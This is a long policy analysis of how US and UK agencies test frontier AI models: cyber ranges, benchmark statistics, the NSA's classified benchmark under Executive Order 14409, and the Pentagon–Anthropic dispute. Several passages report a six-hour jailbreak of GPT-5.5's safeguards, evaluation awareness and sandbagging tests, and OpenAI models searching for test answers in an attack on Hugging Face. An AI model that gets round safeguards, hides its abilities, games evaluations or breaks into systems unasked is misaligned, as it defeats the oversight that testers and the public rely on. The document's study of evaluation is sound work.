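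*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models ran code of their own choosing on the target in about 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. This is the most serious outcome the benchmark measures, since it lets an attacker take over the target. However, the models started with a known flaw and its fix, so the result doesn't show that they could have found the flaws themselves.

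UK AISI's published record covers more kinds of test. UK AISI divides its cyber work into narrow tasks, which test single skills at four levels of difficulty, and ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack. It also tries to break developers' safeguards. Its experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the version it sent back had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked.

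Transformer argues that UK AISI has been better than CAISI at this sort of testing. As evidence, it says that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

The claim is plausible for GPT-5.6. In the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), three headings name UK AISI, covering alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), how well people can monitor its reasoning, and safeguards. No heading names CAISI. But the list omits the subsections on cyber capability, where the GPT-5.5 card had a separate entry for CAISI just before the one for UK AISI, so the GPT-5.6 card could still credit CAISI in a subsection. For Mythos and Fable, the claim rests on Transformer's reading of Anthropic's card.

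Even if Transformer is right about both cards, they are weak evidence about the skill of CAISI's staff, because companies decide what goes into a card and some of CAISI's results may be classified. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent show that it can do this work. The cards are better evidence that the public can learn more from the British institute than from CAISI about how well American safeguards stand up to a government's experts.

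### What ten runs can show

One of UK AISI's ranges, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers usually give the model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

In April 2026 the best result on record was 3 complete attacks in 10 runs, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card. By the summer, one of the strongest models had completed 6 of 10, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The doubling may be partly due to luck, because ten runs are a small sample and a model with a fixed chance of success will do better in some sets of ten than in others.

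Suppose a model finishes each run with probability p and the runs don't affect one another. The chance of exactly k successes in ten runs is then

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick which k runs succeed. A 95% interval for 3 successes contains every value of p that would not make that result too surprising. At p = 7 percent, a model would manage 3 or more successes only about one time in forty. At p = 65 percent, it would manage 3 or fewer equally rarely. The interval therefore runs from about 7 to 65 percent. The same calculation gives these results for other scores:

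| Runs completed out of 10 | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3 to 45% |
| 3 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 | 26 to 88% |
| 7 | 35 to 93% |

Ten runs per model are too few to tell whether these two models differ in ability. The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap from 26 to 65 percent, so both models could have a true rate of, for example, 45 percent. Overlap alone doesn't prove that a difference could be luck, but a direct comparison (Fisher's exact test) supports the same conclusion. If two equally able models had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance would divide the nine at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time.

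The published figures for GPT-5.5 show the same uncertainty. OpenAI's card lists 1 success in 10 on this range, while Digital Today lists 2 in 10. The figures may refer to different versions or different sets of runs, but a gap this small could also be chance.

More runs would help testers tell the models apart, but would cost more. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, testers would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. This could take 4.2 billion tokens per model, compared with 1 billion for ten runs. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the 42 runs would cost $8,400 per model. Detecting a difference between 60 and 70 percent would take about 356 runs of each model, or roughly $71,000 per model.

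A government can afford that, but it may not have enough time. If a run lasted a day and the testers could manage ten at once, 42 runs would take five days and 356 would take 36 days, longer than the 30 days of early access that developers may offer under Executive Order 14409. Each parallel run also needs its own copy of the network and a share of the developer's computers. If the developer changed the model halfway through, the testers might have to start again.

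Testers can learn more from the same runs by recording how far each one got, not just whether it passed. In the joint test, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, while the Chinese model reached step 17. However, models of quite different ability can get stuck on the same hard step near the end.

How much the small sample matters depends on what officials want to know. One success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack by itself. Ten failures are much less reassuring, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31 percent, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

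### Errors that more runs would not fix

Some of the test's limitations would remain even with many more runs. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers left a path through it. The result shows what a model can do to a small, badly protected network once someone has given it access. In a UK AISI test, GPT-5.5 failed to complete a range that simulates an industrial control system.

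Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer show which model is stronger or how quickly models are improving. In the July report, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent on one of CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, and none of the three American models scored below 95 percent on any of them. The same thing is happening with hacking tests. The Decoder reports that every current frontier model has solved all of UK AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, which no model had completed a few months earlier.

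The software and instructions around a model can change its score too. CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when it left out a prompt recommended by the Chinese developer. It also acknowledges it tends to get lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. CAISI's own scores can also vary between reports. Its July report gives the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, while its joint assessment with UK AISI gives 24 percent. The gap is nearly three times the standard error in the July report, so a change in the set-up seems more likely than chance. A legal threshold of 23 percent would have applied to the model under the joint assessment but not under the July report.

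A model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examined GPT-5.5 before release and found clear signs of this in the model's written reasoning in 22.1 percent of samples, up from 17.3 percent for an early version of GPT-5.4. One of its tests looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide its abilities. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, but in 52 percent of the samples where it had a reason to sandbag, it showed that it suspected a test, and sometimes it named the type of test. Good behaviour in these cases is hard to interpret, because the model may be honest or may have worked out what the testers wanted.

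Models can also cheat in the other direction, by getting the answer without having the skill. CAISI has written about cheating on AI agent evaluations on its research blog. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models searched for test answers, was an extreme case. To catch this, testers have to read the records of successful runs, which takes more staff time than reading a score.

New, secret questions can solve part of the problem, and CAISI has been getting help writing them. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, released a benchmark called DualChem. It was the first to come from a research agreement with CAISI announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals. Experts chose questions with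 both harmless and harmful uses because earlier benchmarks had focused on openly malicious requests. Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train their models on it.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. More worryingly, their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

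Scale produced these results itself and hopes to build similar tests for other parts of government. Meta, which also develops frontier models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025. Correct answers about chemistry are also far from enough to make a weapon, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. DualChem can compare models' knowledge of chemistry and how carelessly they share it. To measure how much a model helps a beginner, researchers would have to watch beginners work with and without it.

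In July NIST also introduced a broader programme, the AI Technology Evaluation platform, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. The newspaper also describes national-security concern about models that can carry out cyberattacks. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted model testing to give more weight to security. Some officials saw a dispute over authority and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was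 working closely together, but her statement did not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

The halt was not complete. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and the joint report with UK AISI came out on 23 July. Both were about Chinese models but included new scores for American ones. Officials may have made an exception for foreign models, or relaxed the order for a while. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, and late that month its home page still featured the July assessment.

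Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA should handle serious security questions, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on its findings and businesses use them to avoid unsafe models (Budd, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, asking him to justify the block on reports and the removal of the testing agreements from the website (Khanna, 2026). He also asked why CAISI no longer published findings on censorship in Chinese models. Khanna requested answers by 1 September, though Lutnick had no legal duty to answer a letter from one member.

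There are good reasons for secrecy besides keeping attack methods from criminals. A published test loses its value once developers train on the questions, and a foreign government could learn from it which abilities American testers know how to detect. Companies may also be more willing to share an unreleased model, or to admit a weakness in it, if they trust the government to keep the information confidential.

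Publication matters for equally practical reasons. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a method only if they can see it, and the problems with small samples and scaffolds show that such mistakes exist. People who defend networks need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Publishing also protects the testers. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, which is much harder once the results are public.

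CAISI had already found a reasonable compromise. Its July report gives scores, error bars, token budgets and safeguard settings, but doesn't reveal its private questions or include working attacks. If a result were too dangerous to release, CAISI could delay it until companies had fixed the flaw. The case for secrecy supports withholding particular details, not stopping the reports altogether.

The case for secrecy is especially weak for the rules of testing, because an attacker could learn very little from them. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give the Protect Democracy Project key documents about the voluntary testing framework, which the non-profit had sued for under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides had reached an agreement over the request in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on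 AI Testing Framework*.

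## Secret testing by the National Security Agency

The framework in those documents comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the leading role in judging how much commercial AI models could help hackers. The section is about a page long and contains the only rules the government has published for the programme, so its exact wording matters.

### What section 3 says

The order gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries until 1 August 2026 to create a secret test and a voluntary framework for developers. The defence secretary was to act through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary through CISA's. They had to consult White House advisers and the commerce secretary, who was to act through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing frontier models. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could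 give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing.

The secret test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA but does not need their agreement. Read strictly, this gives the director only the choice of threshold. Under the Federal Register text, developers may ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* takes the common view that the NSA also decides whether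 each model qualifies.

Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter window because companies could comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

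The last clause of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and the order invokes none. But the clause limits only section 3, so officials kept their other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

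A developer can refuse to give the NSA access, but it "can't decline the label," as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X. This is true of a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. The NSA can't test an unreleased model that a developer keeps to itself, so it would be able to apply the label to an uncooperative company only after release.

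### A finished framework without a public text

A White House official confirmed on 3 August, the first working day after the deadline, that the administration had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, staff went through it with selected companies. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the final version, so the companies have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

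Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. The Congressional Research Service had already noted in July that the order did not define "covered frontier model". The classified benchmark may contain a precise threshold, but that wouldn't help a company work out in advance whether its next model will qualify.

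The framework also excludes open-weight models, though the order does not. Officials told developers about this exclusion on the same day that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open-source AI for use worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, the NSA can download and test it without permission, but by then nobody can recall the copies. Early access would therefore be more valuable for these models than for closed ones, which developers can still withdraw or repair after release.

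The government has not said which companies joined. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that reviewed the framework. But a company can attend a meeting and then decline to take part. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not name the participants when he discussed the programme in August, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

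No designation of a model had become public by early December. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate because it was the first model to reach the company's own highest level of cyber risk. The NSA may have designated it secretly, or may not have designated any model.

This secrecy makes it hard to judge how serious a problem non-participation is. The Congressional Research Service worried that major developers might stay out, while other critics think they have little choice but to take part. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call the programme a licensing regime in practice. OpenAI said in June that it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American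 Progress paper connects this with the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing makes some pressure likely, but OpenAI agreed to the request before the framework existed, so the episode does not show that companies now hand over every powerful model.

Some companies wanted the order to go further. OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article notes that mandatory testing would also suit large companies, which can afford reviews more easily than smaller rivals.

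The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmark would have. Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, a centre the order also created to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The NSA's budget is classified, so the public can't check whether the agency has moved money from other work.

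### What would happen in the 30 days

The government has not published its testing procedure. The order and the leaks outline it, and the technical requirements of classified testing suggest some of the remaining details.

| Stage | Developer | NSA and other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the window | Says it has a model that may qualify and provides enough access to find out | Run the classified benchmark and compare the result with the threshold |
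| Handover | Settles terms on confidentiality, use and intellectual property, then provides a nearly finished model | Put the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it |
| Testing | Explains its safeguards and ideally supplies a version that refuses fewer requests | Connect the model to hacking tools, set it secret tasks and read what it did |
| Findings | Decides what to repair | Share results "as appropriate" |
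| End of the window | Releases the model to partners, then to the public | Help choose the partners, with no power under the order to block the release |

The order does not explain how the first stage would work. It offers the government access to covered models, but the NSA needs some access to a model to find out whether it is covered. Either the developer lets the agency run the benchmark before the 30 days begin, or part of the 30 days is spent deciding whether the model is covered.

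Getting access to a model is harder for the NSA than for CAISI, which can send its questions through a company's cloud service. If the NSA did that with a classified question, the question would end up on computers not approved to hold it. The NSA therefore needs the model on a classified government system, or on an isolated system that the company runs with cleared staff. Intelligence agencies have some experience of hosting models this way. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires testing standards for publicly available models that they host in classified environments, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws.

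A copy of the model on a government system would contain the developer's most valuable trade secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to study the protections closely before joining. Axios' sources say the framework limits employees' access to the model during the review, but they don't specify whether these are government employees, company employees or both.

Testing would probably follow the same steps as CAISI's, but with secret tasks. Officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then see almost the same version as customers, but the developer would have little time to change it. Repairing a safeguard may take a week or two, and testers then need to try the repaired version. A serious problem with the model's training could take much longer to fix than the time between submission and release.

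The order does not name an official who must sign off at the end. Axios reports that various administration officials will take part in the review, with no single office in charge. If the NSA found something alarming on day 29, it could ask the company to wait, but officials could force a delay only by using a power from outside the order.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA has long broken into networks and defended them. Its director normally holds several other posts, including command of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, according to a nominee's answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). From this work, the agency's staff know how long a real attack takes, where it usually fails and what foreign intelligence services can already do. They can therefore judge whether a model gives attackers something new or only what a competent criminal could already manage.

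The NSA could also write tests that CAISI can't. The ExploitBench tasks that CAISI uses start from publicly known flaws. The NSA knows of unpublished flaws and could ask a model to find one from scratch, so no developer could have trained the model on the answer. Few other testers in the country could attempt this. The NSA would have to keep the model's output from the developer, and it has not said that its benchmark works this way.

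It has cleared staff and secure computers as well. A civilian office that started from nothing could wait months for security clearances.

The order does not specify which part of the NSA runs the benchmark. The most likely choice is the AI Security Center, which the agency set up in 2023. In October 2024 President Biden told the NSA to develop, through this centre and within 120 days, rapid classified testing of models' ability to assist cyberattacks. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after he left office, and the NSA has not said publicly what it had built by then. The Congressional Research Service says the centre's work with companies under Trump's June 2026 memorandum could also include joint testing.

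### The case against an intelligence agency as judge

The NSA's AI Security Center is best known for advice on protecting AI systems from attackers, such as its 2024 guidance on deploying them securely. That work is different from studying how a model behaves. The NSA has almost no public record of studying whether models deceive their testers, hide abilities or ignore instructions, though it may have done so in secret.

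Even an excellent cyber benchmark would miss some dangers. It could have shown that OpenAI's models had the skill to break into Hugging Face, but not that they were inclined to do so without being told to. And a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would not count as a covered frontier model.

The agency also wants to use these models. In April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos, one of the models that had alarmed officials, while the Pentagon was in a contract dispute with Anthropic. Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models", and Executive Gov describes the NSA's talks with developers as a way to acquire the best AI faster. Using models every day may help the agency judge them better, but it also gives the agency a reason to stay on good terms with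 their developers and to see strong hacking ability as an asset.

Britain arranged access differently. The same Axios report says that the NSA's British counterparts got access to Mythos through UK AISI, the civilian institute that the companies deal with there.

The conflict would be greatest if a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software during a test. The NSA could tell the software's maker, or it could keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and exploited it with an attack tool called EternalBlue. The tool leaked in 2017, and a month later criminals used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals. Executive Order 14409 calls for limits on how the government uses a developer's model, but these terms are in the secret framework. The order does not explicitly require that every flaw found during testing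 be reported.

Outsiders can't check the results either. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not know the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind a result. Ropes & Gray adds that developers had no chance to comment on the criteria, though they usually can comment on a federal standard. It also notes that foreign companies may hesitate to give models to an American spy agency.

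In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a method the NSA had promoted for generating random numbers. Because the method was public, two Microsoft researchers were able to examine it, and a year later they showed that its designer could have built in a back door. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked NSA documents had strengthened that suspicion. Nobody outside the government can examine the AI benchmark in the same way for deliberate weaknesses or ordinary mistakes.

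The NSA can publish a conclusion without revealing its methods. On 2 December 2026, it joined the National Cyber Director's office and CISA in a public statement about frontier models and cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data. Developers had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies reviewed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the call for upgrades in a joint statement, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). Network owners got a warning they could act on, but the warning was not a result from the classified benchmark, and the public still has to trust the agencies and companies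 about how serious the discoveries are.

### The nuclear precedent

The Energy Department started classified testing of a frontier model earlier, in 2024, when Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, test its Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Federal law treats most information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, so Anthropic's own staff could not have had the answers needed to grade the test.

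The government's specialists then wrote a list of warning signs to separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine, at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's engineers to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. According to the company's own figures, released in August 2025, in a trial on artificial prompts the classifier caught about 95 percent of those related to weapons, with no false alarms. In real use it also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the news.

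This is the best public example of a classified evaluation leading to a better safeguard. The NSA could similarly tell a developer which kinds of requests to block without revealing the operation from which it learned why. Copying the whole arrangement would make less sense, because the government holds most of the detailed knowledge about nuclear weapons, while private companies and independent researchers have much of the expertise in hacking. They could help check a cyber benchmark if they were allowed to see some of it.

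Biden's memorandum of October 2024 also asked the Energy Department to build facilities for regularly testing models' nuclear knowledge, with automated tests, a way for human experts to question the models, and a secure way to transfer models in. Section 3 of Trump's order gives the department no specific role, and a model's nuclear knowledge does not affect whether it is a covered frontier model.

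### Research centres as a second assessor

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) contains the most developed proposal for checking the NSA's work. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside party with technical expertise can catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, or the testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, the same office would have to catch its own error.

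The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. It suggests four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government does something similar for cloud services, where outside assessors examine a product before officials authorise it.

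The proposal also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. At present, a bank or power company can't tell what would qualify it for early access, or why a competitor got access and it didn't.

The centres would be more independent of AI developers than of the NSA. All four work for the Defense Department, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The federation counts these relationships as an advantage, since the centres already know the agencies and the work. The centres would probably be good at finding technical errors, but they may be less willing to tell an important client that it has set the wrong threshold or is protecting a model it wants to use. Congress could reduce this problem by choosing a centre that the NSA does not fund and having it send its classified findings to the intelligence committees as well.

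A second assessor would also need time. The federation acknowledges this and considers it manageable, but the order allows only 30 days. If the centre waited for the NSA to finish, it might have only a few days to repeat weeks of work. The centre would do better to review the benchmark and threshold before any model arrives, then run its own sample of tests alongside the NSA's.

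## What the Pentagon can judge, and its position as a customer

Outside the NSA, most of the Pentagon deals with frontier models as a customer. GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, opened in December 2025, and ExecutiveGov reports that it has 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents. A customer that large has to find out whether a model works before relying on it, and it can buy from another company instead. It is less clear whether this gives the military any influence over how companies develop AI. The best evidence so far is its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

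### How the military tests the AI it buys

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in that dispute by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the military came to use Anthropic's model Claude. The department's counterintelligence agency first vetted the company for 18 months, then cleared it for top-secret work. In June 2025 officials approved Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with set baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to questions but does not run or supervise the tests. An installed model does not change by itself, so the testers only have to repeat the tests when a new model replaces it.

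The military can also have a system's intended users test it. In a pilot the department described in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. General benchmarks would have missed many of these, because it takes a doctor to notice when a fluent summary leaves out something a surgeon needs.

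How much testing a system needs depends on the job. If a system fails on a share p of its tasks, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below a given limit, testers need the system to pass enough tests, with no failures, that (1 − p)^n is under 5 percent when p equals the limit.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure |
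|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

An office can tolerate a chatbot that gets one memo in a hundred wrong, but few commanders would accept that error rate in a system that picks targets. Nobody can afford 30,000 realistic trials of a weapon, so testers rely heavily on simulation. The calculation behind that number also assumes that the tests resemble actual use, but in a war the enemy will look for inputs that make the system fail.

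These tests can show that a finished model suits a task, but they reveal little about how the developer trained it or what its prototypes did during development. The OpenAI prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for sale, so no customer would have tested it. Buyers also check only for faults that affect them. A model that writes supply orders well might also help someone make a pathogen, but a supply officer would have no reason to test for that.

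### The people who do the testing

When the Pentagon's AI office reached full operation in June 2022, its leaders included a chief technology officer, a chief of AI assurance and a head of responsible AI, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official, according to Demarest's (2022) *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*.

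Much of that arrangement is gone. In July 2025 the office said it was eliminating the chief technology officer's directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told the trade publication MeriTalk that this would have "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* does not report where the employees went. In August, MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reported that senior leaders and technical staff had been leaving in a wave since the start of Trump's second term. Politico had reported in April that nearly everyone in the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software specialists inside the office, was resigning.

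The office's current chief, Cameron Stanley, took over in January 2026 and is its fourth permanent head since 2022. He came from Amazon's cloud business and had earlier run Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse military imagery. His predecessor, Douglas Matty, left within a year for a missile-defence programme. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, with little practical effect. The rules on buying AI and using it responsibly have not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

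The change in the reporting line probably matters more. Since August 2025 the office's chief has answered to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, who is also building the White House task force's incident-reporting system. An official promised at the time that the move would add no "review layers". Michael's directorate has plenty of engineers, so the office may have gained some technical help. But the office's testers sometimes have to recommend delay, and they now work for an official whose job is to get AI into use quickly.

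The Pentagon also has an independent office for operational testing, in which the troops who will use equipment try it under realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to evaluate their own weapons. Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. On 28 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office mainly oversees large weapons programmes, so the cut will probably matter less for office chatbots than for frontier models built into weapons or command systems.

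Nobody outside the department knows how many AI specialists remain, and the department may not know either. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had neither defined its AI workforce nor identified which civilian employees belonged to it, so it couldn't tell how many more it needed. Officials may have done the count since, but the departures of 2025 came after the audit.

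The department has plenty of money for AI in general. Its fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, the first request to give them their own budget line. Most of that was for drones, other uncrewed vehicles and their software. Priorities and headcounts are a rough guide to how well the remaining staff test, and the services also have their own test organisations.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

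In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon's AI office worth up to $200 million. The military was already using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Its terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding on each target. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce these terms.

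That autumn, while planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth required similar wording in AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal warfare on its own, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

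The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a vendor the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

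On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on civilian work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban. The formal designations of 3 March were narrower. They barred Anthropic from the department's supply chain, both as a contractor and as a subcontractor, so other firms could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

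### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One was section 3252 of the defence code, which Congress passed because it was worried about sabotaged components. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
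| Court and date | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No; the dissenting judge disagreed |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No; they acted on its refusal of a contract term |
| Did skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No, a harmless error |
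| Result | Designation struck down, permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The appeals court's decision depended on the word "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that somebody will manipulate a product to disrupt its function. Anthropic said Congress meant sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas answered for the majority that a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions" (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

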